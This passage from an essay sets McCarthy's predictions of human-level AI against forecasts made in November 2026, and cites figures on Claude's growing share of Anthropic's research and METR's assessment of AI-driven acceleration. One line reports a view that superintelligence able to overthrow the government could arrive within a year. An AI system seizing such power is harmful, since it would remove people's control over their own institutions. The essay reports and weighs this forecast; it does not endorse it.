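Independence is also some way off. A model can use what it reads during a task, but its developers usually have to train it again to change what it permanently knows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, "We are not there yet". But the human share of the work is shrinking. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

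Human-level AI in McCarthy's sense therefore does not exist in December 2026. His definition refers to achieving goals "in the world", and he listed the keys as a requirement. Someone could reasonably disagree by counting only goals that a person can achieve with a computer. The best models are better than most people at many of those, and in mathematics they have solved problems that no one had solved before. They also have the general knowledge that McCarthy found lacking in chess programs.

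In 1987, McCarthy expected AI to surpass people in science at about the time it reached human level. Instead, AI proved theorems that no person had managed to prove while it still could not reliably fold a shirt. McCarthy thought of human level as a single point that a machine would reach and then pass. Systems have passed human level in some abilities years before others, so people may well give different dates for when AI reached it.

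### The forecasts of November 2026

By late 2026 some well-informed people expected human-level AI within a few years. Patel wrote on 13 November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of the view of Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that unless developers slow down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

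Two of these forecasters had recently expected a much longer wait. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, Patel suggested a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. Erdil appeared that year in an episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean about 2055.

Patel said he changed his mind mainly because of the speed of progress in mathematics and evidence that AI was already accelerating AI research. He cited METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

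All these forecasts fit the range McCarthy gave in 1977 or 1987, but they fit less well with his habit of restarting the range each time someone asked. If he had given his usual answer in November 2026, the earliest date would have been 2031. Patel and Kokotajlo would both have considered that probably too late, even though they were predicting AI that would outperform any human expert, a higher standard than his. For most of his life, "at least five years" was a safe warning against hype, but informed people now dispute it.

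McCarthy's more specific remarks fit Erdil's forecast better. In 2006 he thought human-level AI likely by 2056, and a year later he was inclined to bet on this century. Erdil's median of 2040 falls within both periods, so both remarks could turn out right.

There is some reason to trust the new forecasts more than the old ones. Armstrong and colleagues thought experts were bad at predicting when AI would arrive partly because they got almost no feedback. Forecasters now get feedback every few months, when METR or Epoch AI tests a new model, and McCarthy had nothing comparable. But Erdil and Kokotajlo can see the same published results and still disagree by more than a factor of two about the chance of superhuman AI before 2029. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself through better algorithms alone, without much more computing power or data. Nobody has observed that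 process long enough to know how far it goes.
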